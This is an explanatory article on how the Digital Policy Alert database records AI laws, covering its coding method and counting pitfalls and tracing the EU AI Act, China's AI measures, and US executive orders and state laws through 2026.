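# How the Digital Policy Alert records AI laws and regulations worldwide, and what its record shows

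## What is the Digital Policy Alert, and what does it count as an AI rule?

The Digital Policy Alert is a public database of government actions affecting the digital economy, including laws, bills, guidelines and investigations of companies. The St. Gallen Endowment for Prosperity Through Trade, a Swiss non-profit foundation, has run it since 2021. The database covers artificial intelligence along with many other subjects, such as data protection, online content, competition and digital taxes. Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly collection of AI statistics, draws on it for counts of AI laws. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) is a chart based on those counts.

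The endowment launched in 2020 with support from the University of St. Gallen, the Max Schmidheiny Foundation and the trade economist Simon Evenett, according to the World Economic Forum's short profile, *St. Gallen Endowment for Prosperity through Trade*. Its first large project, the Global Trade Alert, tracks trade policy. The Digital Policy Alert launched in April 2021, according to the University of Zurich's *The Digital Policy Alert*. Johannes Fritz heads both the endowment and the Digital Policy Alert, with Tommaso Giardini as associate director.

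Weeks before that, Evenett and Fritz (2021), in *Mapping Policies Affecting Digital Trade*, explained why they thought such a record was missing. Digital rules span many fields of law, which makes them expensive to collect. Academics gain little from years of data gathering, and staff at international organisations benefit more from quick results. Existing compilations served narrower purposes. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies, kept an index of barriers to trade in digital services. Evenett and Fritz found only 143 measures in it for 2010 to 2020, though some other entries lacked a year of implementation. The European Centre for International Political Economy, a Brussels think tank, had collected over 1,700 measures from 64 jurisdictions by the end of 2017, but it focused on trade restrictions.

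Evenett and Fritz wanted a "mapping" that recorded the same facts about every measure, using a method fixed beforehand and kept up for years. An index, by contrast, requires assumptions about how much each measure matters. They also acknowledged that any tally can mislead, because one broad law covering many sectors can reach further than a series of narrow ones.

The project is motivated by a concern about trade. Its founders fear that badly designed national rules will split the digital economy into separate markets, as they wrote in the World Economic Forum's *How to improve digital economy regulation through increased transparency* (2021). This view influences their analyses more than the entries, because each entry links to a government's own document. The same article, which does not mention AI, reports more than 700 changes proposed in 2021 and almost 300 developments in data governance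 alone.

The Digital Policy Alert began by covering nine areas of law in Europe and the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. By April 2022 it covered 11 areas (Fritz, 2022, *The state of digital trade barriers and internet fragmentation*). In February 2025 the team added eight African countries: Algeria, Egypt, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Rwanda. In a talk that July, Giardini also listed six members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc (Giardini, 2025, *Introducing the Digital Policy Alert*). By October 2026 the team was monitoring over 60 jurisdictions every day (Buza and Taha, 2026, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*). The record also has entries for Chile, which belongs to none of the groups Giardini listed. It starts in 2020, so it leaves out earlier laws that have not changed since then.

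### How an entry comes about

*The DPA Activity Tracker Handbook* (Fritz and Giardini, 2025), first published in April 2024, describes the team's method, which combines software with human judgement. The process starts from official sources, such as a parliament's page for a bill or a regulator's press release. A team member then classifies each item by which authority is acting and what the measure would do. Giardini describes the check that follows as a two-step review. The published entry has a short description and a link to the official source, so readers can check the classification against the original.

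After publishing an entry, the team adds later steps to it, such as a committee vote or a duty beginning to apply, each with its own date, description and official link. The handbook calls the subject of an entry an "intervention"; the tracker's website also uses the plainer term "policy change". Each dated step is an "event", and the "life cycle" is the whole path from the first proposal to a possible revocation.

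Suppose a government sends its parliament a bill on 3 March 2025 that would require chatbots to tell users they are talking to a machine. The team records a policy change with one event, the introduction, and gives it the status "under deliberation". In June the lower house passes the bill, which adds a second event but doesn't change the status. In October the upper house adopts it, and this third event changes the status to "adopted". The act enters into force on 1 January 2026 but gives companies a year to prepare, so the fourth event changes the status to "in grace period". When the duty starts to apply a year later, a fifth event changes the status to "in force". If parliament repeals the act in 2030, a sixth event is added to the same policy change and its status becomes "revoked".

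When one text does several things, the team often splits it into several policy changes, one for each policy instrument, or kind of requirement. A free trade agreement between Singapore and the Pacific Alliance, a Latin American trade bloc, has one entry for its ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions and another for its cybersecurity provisions. Both entries give 3 May 2025 as the date of entry into force. The titles of AI entries often show the same practice. Chile's AI bill appears as "Design requirements in Bill regulating Artificial Intelligence systems", and in November 2026 the Digital Policy Alert listed the European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act as "including design requirements". A long AI law can therefore add more policy changes to a total than a short one.

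Mistaking events for policy changes can make the record look nearly twice as large. At the end of April 2026, Civic Tech Field Guide's *Digital Policy Alert (DPA) Activity Tracker* listed 23,243 events advancing 12,806 policy changes, or about 1.8 events for each change. In July 2025, Giardini had spoken of just over 10,000 interventions, which is consistent with the count of policy changes. But in an email to subscribers, the Digital Policy Alert (2026) advertised "23,000+ digital policy interventions", which matches the count of events. Comparing that figure with Giardini's would wrongly suggest that the record had more than doubled in under a year.

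### Where AI sits among the tags

Every entry has tags that determine which searches will find it. The implementer is the country or body that acts. The policy area is the field of law, such as competition or taxation, and the policy instrument describes the requirement more specifically within that area. The economic activity is the kind of business the measure targets. Other tags give the branch of government and the level at which the measure applies, such as national or supranational. On the overview pages, two switches filter measures by whether they are binding and whether governments have implemented them.

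This scheme classifies AI mainly as an economic activity, under the label "ML and AI development" (ML stands for machine learning). The policy area is a separate choice, so two AI rules can fall under quite different policy areas. Entries from Digital Policy Alert's *Activity Tracker* show this variety, as does Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Regulation laying down harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence*, which covers one part of the EU's AI Act.

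| Entry | Policy area | Policy instrument | Economic activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile's AI bill, design requirements | Design and testing standards | Design requirement | ML and AI development |
| EU AI Act, organisational requirements | Other operating conditions | Organisational requirement | ML and AI development |
| UNICEF statement on AI-generated sexualised images of children | Content moderation | Content moderation regulation | User-generated content platforms; ML and AI development |
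| UN resolution setting up a scientific panel on AI | Design and testing standards | Artificial Intelligence authority governance | ML and AI development |
| UN Pact for the Future and Global Digital Compact | Design and testing standards | Artificial Intelligence authority governance | Cross-cutting |
| APEC leaders' Gyeongju Declaration | Data governance | Cross-border data transfer regulation | Cross-cutting |

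None of these entries, the latest from February 2026, has AI as its policy area. The closest match is an instrument called "Artificial Intelligence authority governance", which falls under design and testing standards. This arrangement makes sense for a database that began with the digital economy as a whole. It also suits how governments regulate AI, since the Digital Policy Alert found in May 2024 that their AI rules drew on ten policy areas.

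This makes it harder to compile a complete list. The last two rows of the table concern AI at least in part. The Gyeongju Declaration, by the leaders of the Asia-Pacific trade forum APEC, includes measures to support AI development, and the *Activity Tracker* files the UN pact under an instrument named for AI. Both are listed under the economic activity "cross-cutting", so a search for "ML and AI development" alone would miss them. Searching by policy area would work even less well, because no single area contains all the AI rules.

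The team also curates collections on particular subjects, which it calls threads. According to the Digital Policy Alert, its thread on regulating AI held 1,090 changes from 208 countries at the end of March 2025. The number of countries is several times the number of jurisdictions the team monitors daily, probably because of the implementer tag. A declaration by the United Nations has "UN members" as its implementer, which adds nearly every country in the world to the count.

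### More than statutes

The AI rules in this record include non-binding documents as well as laws. Fritz describes the scope as covering action by any branch of government, including executive orders, enforcement and court proceedings in which a public body is a party. The types of policy change include laws, orders, investigations, treaties, declarations and "outlines", a label that covers guidance and policy papers. UNESCO's consultation paper on approaches to AI regulation has its own entry, with the status "processing consultation". A statement on AI-generated imagery that 61 data protection authorities adopted in February 2026 also has its own entry, and it appears in the *Activity Tracker* as one policy change, so in a raw count it counts the same as a statute that imposes fines.

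Bills enter the record when someone proposes them, whether or not they become law. In April 2022 Fritz counted almost 300 entries that had seen activity since January 2021 and had neither concluded nor been formally withdrawn. He considered them a strength, because companies and ministries need to see which rules may be coming. A count of rules in force has to exclude pending bills, and the status tag is a safer guide for this than the event labels, which can mislead. The latest event for Chile's AI bill, for example, is a "law passage" of 13 October 2025, when the Chamber of Deputies approved it. Its status remained "under deliberation" because approval by one chamber had not made it law.

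A comparison Fritz made that same month shows how much broad coverage changes the count. He took the US Trade Representative's yearly report on foreign trade barriers and kept only the binding measures adopted since January 2021 in the G20, the EU and Switzerland. There were 64, from 23 jurisdictions. For the same places and period, his own database held 258 digital trade barriers, from 38 jurisdictions. Fritz was judging his own product, and 50 of the 258 were American measures, which the US report excludes by design. Without those 50, the database still had more than three times as many measures as the report.

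Other AI trackers cover different material. The OECD.AI Policy Navigator gathers initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, a wider reach than the Digital Policy Alert's daily monitoring. Much of its content is not regulation, such as Canada's national AI strategy, an Indonesian task force on AI in healthcare and a Turkish system that marks open-ended exam answers. It is therefore the better choice for a list of what governments are doing with AI themselves. The *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), consists of notes organised by country. Its notes on Argentina range from a government round table on AI to plans for nuclear power to supply data centres. The tracker is useful for learning one country's position, but less suited to counting, which needs dated steps and uniform tags like those in the Digital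 Policy Alert.

### Using the record

Anyone can filter the database by jurisdiction, policy area, economic activity, branch of government or type of event, and download the results. The Civic Tech Field Guide lists the licence as Creative Commons Attribution 4.0, which allows reuse with credit. A free notification service sends updates every Monday, which users can limit to the subjects they choose. The team also writes a monthly roundup for the online magazine Tech Policy Press. The *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (2024) already had a section on AI regulation, as current editions do. The section headings are editorial and do not follow the database's tags. In the October 2026 roundup, Buza and Taha placed Türkiye's investigation of Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above search results, under competition.

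Clairk, a companion tool, holds the full text of laws. According to the Digital Policy Alert, users can search a law, compare its versions with changes highlighted in colour, and see how it relates to guidance and enforcement cases. A chatbot answers questions from official documents. According to the team's introduction to the database, Clairk is a free suite.

The newest way to search the database is through an AI assistant. In early 2026 the team connected it to Anthropic's Claude through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking assistants to outside data. Users ask questions in ordinary language, and Claude searches the entries and answers with links to the official sources. This was the first part of the service the team said it would charge for. The connection was free during a test period, with professional subscriptions and enterprise licences planned for April 2026.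 In November 2026 Buza and Taha still offered the full dataset for download and the notifications for free, and mentioned the connection without giving its price.

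## How does the record follow the EU AI Act and China's AI measures?

The European Union put most of its AI rules into a single law, the AI Act, which took more than three years to pass. China has issued a series of shorter measures, each aimed at one use of AI and produced by several ministries and agencies. The Digital Policy Alert splits each text into entries by policy instrument, so the AI Act has at least five entries and a short Chinese measure can have three.

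### The AI Act's path to adoption

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems. For chatbots and deepfakes, it mainly requires transparency. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, then had to approve it.

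Most dates in the table below come from *Implemented AI Act including data protection measures*, Digital Policy Alert's entry for the Act's data protection rules. The entry does not record the Act's signature or publication, so those dates come from *Artificial intelligence act*, the European Parliament's short history of the law.

| Date | Step | Status in the tracker |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission publishes its proposal | Under deliberation |
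| 6 December 2022 | Council adopts its position | Under deliberation |
| 11 May 2023 | Parliament's lead committees adopt a draft position | Under deliberation |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position | Under deliberation |
| 9 December 2023 | Parliament and Council reach a provisional deal | Under deliberation |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament passes the Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions | Under deliberation |
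| 21 May 2024 | Council adopts the Act | Adopted |
| 13 June 2024 | Signature | No event |
| 12 July 2024 | Publication in the EU's Official Journal | No event |
| 1 August 2024 | Entry into force | In grace period |

The EU AI Act's status stayed the same for three years while its text changed a good deal, so a download of the status column alone would not show the changes. The Council's version narrowed the definition of an AI system and added provisions on general-purpose AI (systems that can serve many purposes). Parliament's version substantially amended the list of banned systems, set layered rules for general-purpose models and created an AI Office to help apply the law consistently.

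The tracker's dates match those in the Council of the EU's *Timeline* wherever both list a step, but its descriptions are slightly less accurate. The description of the event of 14 June 2023 gives the date as 14 May. The same error appears in Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including Artificial Intelligence authority governance provisions*, a parallel entry on the bodies that supervise AI. The team probably reuses descriptions across entries, which would copy any errors in them.

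### Staged application and the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its main duties start later, in stages. In 2026 the EU changed several of the start dates through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The original dates below come from slides by Juzak, a policy officer at the European AI Office. The new dates come from the Council, except the start of the new ban, which comes from *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, an explainer by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

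| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models; supervisory bodies | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
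| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| National "sandboxes" for testing AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Ban on AI that generates intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | Not in the Act | 2 December 2026 |

The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, Parliament voted on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The law was published on 24 July, according to NetLaw's *The EU's AI Act Is Already Changing*. It entered into force three days later, six days before the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems would have started.

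The tracker records the Omnibus separately from the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, filed under consumer protection, lists five events. It omits the Council's agreement on its negotiating position on 13 March 2026, although the AI Act's entries include the equivalent step from December 2022. The number of events is therefore only a rough guide to how long a procedure took. The amendment was still much faster than the Act, taking about eight months compared with 39.

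Besides the delays, the Omnibus contains the new ban, which was not in the Commission's proposal. Parliament initiated it during the negotiations, as the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. Lewis Silkin also describes a softer AI literacy duty, which requires companies to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. Parliament and Council restored a duty to register systems that their providers consider exempt from the high-risk category. The AI Office also gained enforcement powers over AI systems embedded in very large online platforms and search engines, according to the team's *Global Digital Policy Roundup* for July 2026.

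The Digital Policy Alert enters known future steps in advance, which is awkward for users when the dates change. In March 2026, its data protection entry still ended with 2 August 2027, the old date for high-risk systems built into products. A notification email from the tracker gave 2 August 2026 as the start date for data protection, registration and cybersecurity duties for stand-alone high-risk systems. The Omnibus moved both dates, so anyone using an older download has to check them against the amended law.

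An entry can also be marked "in force" before some of its main duties apply. The data protection entry has had this status since 2 February 2025, when the bans began to apply, but the Act's requirements for the data used to train and test high-risk systems will not apply before December 2027. A count of AI rules in force in 2025 would still include this entry.

### August 2026 and the rules beneath the Act

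Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act has required deepfakes to carry clear labels and chatbots to tell users that they are dealing with AI, according to Xinhua's report on the Commission's announcement, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). More than 180 organisations had signed a voluntary code on how to comply.

The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models started the same day. Developers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and older ones have until 2027 to comply, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*. The AI Office lacked the means to enforce the duties in the first year. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrections and impose fines, according to Gao Ya (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*,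 an article on the Act's enforcement phase for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The tracker's entry on supervisory bodies includes an event for the AI Office's competence on the day these powers began.

Regulators and standards bodies keep adding rules under the Act. In July 2026 the Commission published guidelines on the transparency duties, and two European standards bodies adopted a quality management standard for companies that have to comply. In October the Commission consulted on its enforcement procedure. The team's roundups report all three developments and link each finding to an entry in the database.

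The record also includes measures by individual member states. Italy, which has had a national AI law since 2025, has issued two decrees. The *Global Digital Policy Roundup* for September 2026 lists a decree implementing the Act's provisions on liability, and Buza and Taha list a legislative decree, reported for October, that designates the national authorities. Other member states have been slow to set up supervision. According to Gao, only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of their single contact point for market surveillance by March 2026, though the deadline was August 2025. As the rest do so, the record could gain many national entries without any new EU law.

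### China's series of measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, is the main author of China's AI rules, usually acting with other departments. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US think tank, argues that top Communist Party leaders sometimes give broad guidance but have not been the key players in shaping these rules, contrary to the common view that they dictate them.

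All five measures in the table are binding. The dates come from the tracker, except those for labelling, which come from *China released new measures for labelling AI-generated and synthetic content* (2025), on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge.

| Measure | Issuing bodies | Draft published | Adopted | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | Cyberspace Administration, ministries of industry and public security, market regulator | 27 August 2021 | 31 December 2021 | 1 March 2022 |
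| Deep synthesis | Cyberspace Administration, ministries of industry and public security | 28 January 2022 | 25 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 |
| Generative AI | Cyberspace Administration and six other bodies | 11 April 2023 | 10 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 |
| Labelling of AI-generated content | Cyberspace Administration, ministries of industry and public security, broadcasting regulator | September 2024 | 14 March 2025 (release) | 1 September 2025 |
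| Human-like AI companions | Cyberspace Administration and four other bodies | 27 December 2025 | 10 April 2026 | 15 July 2026 |

**Recommendation algorithms** choose what people see in a news feed or an online shop. Under the 2022 rules, users must be able to switch them off or choose an option that ignores their personal characteristics. The wording appears in *算法推荐终于可关闭,中国规定开世界先河*, a Chinese commentary translated by the US think tank CSIS. The rules also created a registry of algorithms, which Carnegie considers a cornerstone of Chinese AI governance. The Digital Policy Alert has one entry for the rules under content moderation and another, *Registration requirement in Internet Information Service Algorithms Recommendation Management Regulations*, for the registry. Both list the same four events: the consultation's opening and closing, adoption, and entry into force.

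The adoption date depends on which step counts as adoption. The Cyberspace Administration of China approved the text at an internal meeting on 16 November 2021, according to its official notice, *Internet Information Service Algorithm Recommendation Management Regulations* (2022). The tracker uses 31 December, the date of the joint order.

**Deep synthesis** is the Chinese legal term for using AI to generate or alter text, images, sound and video, as in deepfakes. The main duty is to label the result. Providers must also carry out security assessments, and people must receive notice if someone edits their biometric information, according to the summary *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* in AGORA, a collection of AI laws. The Digital Policy Alert splits these provisions into at least three entries. It tags the data protection and registration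 entries as "ML and AI development". It tags the content moderation entry, *Implemented Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet Information Services*, as "cross-cutting", so a search by the AI tag would miss it.

**The generative AI measures** make providers responsible for their services' output, which must follow "core socialist values". Training data must come from lawful sources. The measures cover services offered to the public in China, but not research and development that isn't put to public use. Digital Policy Alert's own translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, shows how closely the Chinese texts depend on one another. The measures refer providers to the deep synthesis provisions for labelling, and to the algorithm rules for registering services that could influence public opinion. The tracker counts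 the three texts separately, although they work somewhat like chapters of one law.

**The labelling measures** of 2025 made the earlier duty more specific. Providers must add visible labels, and hidden ones in the file's metadata. Online platforms must check that metadata and warn users when it identifies content as AI-generated, according to AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*. A mandatory technical standard took effect on the same day as the measures, according to the law firm Rahmat Lim's *China further regulates AI-generated content*. The tracker lists the standard separately under design requirements, in Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee's standard on labeling method*.

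**The companion measures** cover AI services that imitate a human personality. They ban manipulating users through emotional dependence and providing virtual partners or relatives to minors. Providers must identify underage users and get parental consent for those under 14. They must also file a safety assessment before launch, and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*.

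These measures have at least three entries, and their English titles differ. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Interim Measures* uses "anthropomorphic" for the services, while Digital Policy Alert's *Content moderation regulation in Interim Measures* uses "humanised", so a search for one word can miss an entry that uses the other. The entries' histories differed too. In April 2026, the content moderation entry listed only the adoption and the coming entry into force, while the entry on supervisory bodies also lists the consultation's opening and closing.

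China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from September 2026, is not binding. According to the *Policy Tracker* of the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body, the framework addresses AI agents, AI in robots and other physical machines, autonomous cyber threats and loss of control, and may shape future standards and regulation. The Digital Policy Alert can label such documents as regulation. Its entry on version 2.0, which a standards committee issued in September 2025, is titled *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Governance Framework* and classified as "cybersecurity regulation". The filter for binding measures is therefore a safer guide to whether a document is binding than the words "adopted" and "regulation" in its entry.

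Enforcement also adds entries to the record. In September 2025, China's Cyberspace Administration published ten model cases, including some on AI rules. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China typical network security cases* records the publication as a policy change separate from the deep synthesis provisions it helps enforce.

### How the two styles affect a count

For the AI Act, the tracker has separate entries on data protection, cybersecurity, registration, organisational requirements and supervisory bodies. The entries on data protection and supervisory bodies have 11 and 10 events, and the first eight are the same in both. Together they list 21 events on only 12 different dates. Parliament's vote of March 2024 appears in both, so a chart of EU activity by month would count it at least twice.

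The Chinese entries are shorter, usually with four events, but the record also splits Chinese measures across multiple entries. The rules on algorithms, deep synthesis, generative AI and AI companions have at least nine entries in total, compared with the five identified for the much broader AI Act, so the number of entries does not show that China regulates AI more heavily. Someone who wants to count laws could group entries that link to the same official text, which also works when their English titles differ.

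The branch-of-government tag doesn't clearly separate the two styles either. The AI Act's data protection entry is tagged "legislature", but its entry on supervisory bodies is tagged "executive". China's algorithm rules have both tags, although four government departments issued them. Filtering by branch would therefore group part of the AI Act with executive action and some Chinese departmental rules with legislation.

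In the record, the five Chinese measures took four to twelve months from published draft to entry into force. The AI Act took 39 months, and its first bans applied six months after that. Part of the gap reflects the Act's much wider scope. The record starts when a government publishes a proposal or draft, so these times exclude earlier preparation. The Omnibus, a narrower text, took eight months, which is within the Chinese range.

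## What does the record hold for the United States and the other G20 members?

The United States has no general AI statute. Its AI rules come from presidential orders, a few narrow federal laws and many state laws. The Digital Policy Alert lists both state laws and federal measures under "United States of America", so users need the tag for level of implementation to tell them apart.

### Executive orders

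An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. Congress does not vote on it, and a later president can cancel it. LawAI, a legal research institute, pointed out in a commentary on a draft of the December 2025 order that a president generally cannot override state laws by executive order. Trump's January 2025 order includes a clause saying that it creates no rights that anyone could enforce against the government (The White House, 2025).

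The table shows the main AI orders since 2023. The last two columns come from the tracker, which may have other entries for the same orders.

| Signed | Order | Main aim | Entries | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | 14110 (Biden) | Safety standards and reporting for AI | At least 4 | Revoked |
| 23 January 2025 | 14179 (Trump) | Fewer barriers to American AI development | At least 1 | Adopted |
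| 11 December 2025 | 14365 (Trump) | One light national standard in place of state laws | At least 1 | In force |
| 2 June 2026 | Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security (Trump) | Security of advanced AI | At least 4 | Adopted |

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (The White House, 2023) gave many agencies tasks on AI, and the Digital Policy Alert records these in separate entries by subject. *Executive order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* covers the safety guidelines that NIST, the federal standards agency, had to write. *Public procurement access in Executive Order* covers government purchasing, and *Signed Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* covers copyright. Another entry covers the duty to report on the development of "dual-use" models, meaning powerful models that could also serve harmful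 ends.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Each of the four entries then gained a second event, and its status changed from "adopted" to "revoked". The record therefore contains at least four revocations from this one decision. In the procurement entry, the new event has the type "order" and the action "termination".

Agencies carried out the order for almost 15 months, but none of these entries ever had the status "in force", so someone using the record to count the AI rules in force in 2024 would miss the order. Some of the agencies' work also remained in effect at first after the revocation. According to the tracker's summary, Trump told agencies to stop implementing the revoked orders immediately, but gave two White House councils 45 days to review the actions already taken under them.

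Trump's Order 14148 cancelled Biden's AI order along with a long list of his other actions, according to notes to the US Code reposted by CustomsMobile. Trump's replacement order came three days later. Digital Policy Alert records the replacement separately, under the title *Executive Order on Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, as a new policy change with a single event. The record therefore does not show directly that one president's AI policy replaced another's.

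**The December 2025 order** targets state AI laws. Congress had already declined to block them: in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Executive Order on establishing the National Policy Framework* summarises what Trump ordered instead:

- The Attorney General must set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
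- The Commerce Department must identify state laws that conflict with the national policy, and set conditions linking federal broadband grants to states' AI laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission must start work on a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models.
- The Federal Trade Commission must issue a policy statement on when federal law overrides state laws that would make AI models deceive people.

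The administration also has to work with Congress on a national standard that would override conflicting state laws. Until Congress passes one, state laws remain valid unless a court blocks them.

This is the only order in the table with the status "in force". Digital Policy Alert's *Presidential Executive Order on a National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework* codes the signature as "implementation", while the other orders' entries code it as "adoption". Presidential orders normally take effect when the president signs them, so the difference probably reflects a coding choice. A search for federal AI orders in force would find this one but miss the orders of January 2025 and June 2026.

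**The June 2026 order** also has several entries. *Artificial intelligence authority governance in Executive Order* covers how responsibility for AI security is divided, and *President signed Executive Order on Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* covers testing. Separate entries cover performance monitoring and cybersecurity. The tracker files the cybersecurity entry under data governance and the other three under design and testing standards.

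On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary accord on the safety of the most advanced models, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The companies promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. The accord is not a law. Trump had dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" earlier that month.

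### Congress

The clearest example of a federal AI-related statute is the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The act criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Online platforms had a year to set up a complaints process, and since 19 May 2026 they have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

The act covers a type of content, regardless of the technology that produced it. A search for AI rules can easily miss measures like this. For example, Buza and Taha placed a German draft bill on sexualised deepfakes under content moderation in their roundup for October 2026.

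Congress has not passed broader AI bills. In September 2026 Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to Lau and colleagues, while other members introduced a new wave of AI bills. The two blocked bills can still go through the ordinary procedure, but any bill not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Supporters would then have to reintroduce it, so a simple count of bills could include the same proposal twice.

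### State laws

States have passed much more AI legislation than Congress. The dates below come from the tracker and the states' own records where available, except those for California's SB 243, which are public record. New York's signing date comes from AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*.

| Law | Introduced | Signed | Start date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 | 10 April 2024 | 17 May 2024 | 1 February 2026, then 30 June 2026 | Replaced before it took effect |
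| Colorado SB 26-189 | 1 May 2026 | 14 May 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Signed, main duties not yet in force |
| California SB 53 | 7 January 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | In force |
| California SB 243 | January 2025 | 13 October 2025 | 1 January 2026 | In force |
| Texas HB 149 | 14 March 2025 | 22 June 2025 | 1 January 2026 | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 5 March 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | Signed, not yet in force |

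**Colorado** passed a broad law in 2024 to protect people from discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or lending. Lawmakers could not agree on changes, so in August 2025 they postponed its start by five months, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated* (2025). Elon Musk's xAI then challenged the law as unconstitutional, and the US Department of Justice joined the case on xAI's side. On 27 April 2026 a federal magistrate judge blocked the state from enforcing the law, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* (2026).

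Four days later, lawmakers introduced a replacement, which the governor signed within two weeks. Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) sets out the new duties, which apply to systems that process personal data and materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance or health care. Developers must give the organisations using such a system documentation on its intended uses, training data and limitations. Those organisations must tell people when they are dealing with the system. If a decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to explain the system's role in plain language, and the person can ask for a human to reconsider it. Until 2030 the attorney general must give companies 60 days to fix a violation, where a fix is possible, before taking action.

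Colorado's 2024 law never took effect, as Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset AI Regulation* (2026) confirms. But in June 2026, Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Bill for an Act Concerning Consumer Protections* still listed it as in force from 1 February 2026. The team had not changed the original start date after the law was delayed or after it was repealed. A user who relied on this entry would have thought Colorado companies already had to comply with the law.

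Digital Policy Alert has another entry for the same law, *Introduced Bill for an Act Concerning Consumer Protections*, which covers the bill's design requirements. Its status is "rejected" from 8 May 2024, the day the Colorado House adopted the rest of the bill. This detail is useful for studying how the bill changed, but it means that one law appears as both an adopted and a rejected policy change.

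The tracker tags both entries for the 2024 law as "national", although the law covered only Colorado. It tags the replacement as "subnational" in Digital Policy Alert's *Colorado Governor signed Act concerning the use of automated decision-making technology*. Filtering for national measures would therefore include the 2024 law, which never took effect, and exclude its replacement.

**Texas** narrowed its law before passing it. The first bill, HB 1709 of December 2024, set comprehensive design requirements for high-risk AI in the private sector. Its successor, HB 149, dropped them and focused on banning specific harmful uses, particularly by state agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act was reintroduced to State House*. The final law still sets some basic duties for companies that develop or use AI. Proving discrimination under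 the law requires evidence of intent, which is harder to establish than a discriminatory effect. The law also contains several safe harbours and overrides local AI rules, as DLA Piper's *Texas adopts the Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) explains.

Digital Policy Alert's entry *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Council* records both Texas bills as one policy change, which avoids counting the same proposal twice and keeps its history together. The tracker's description of the second bill gives the wrong date, 14 March 2024, which is nine months before the first bill existed. The entry's timeline has the correct year, 2025.

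**California** regulates AI through many separate laws and passed more than a dozen in 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and transparency reports, sets up a way to report critical safety incidents, and protects whistleblowers, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend or partner. Operators must disclose that the user is talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a protocol for conversations about suicide.

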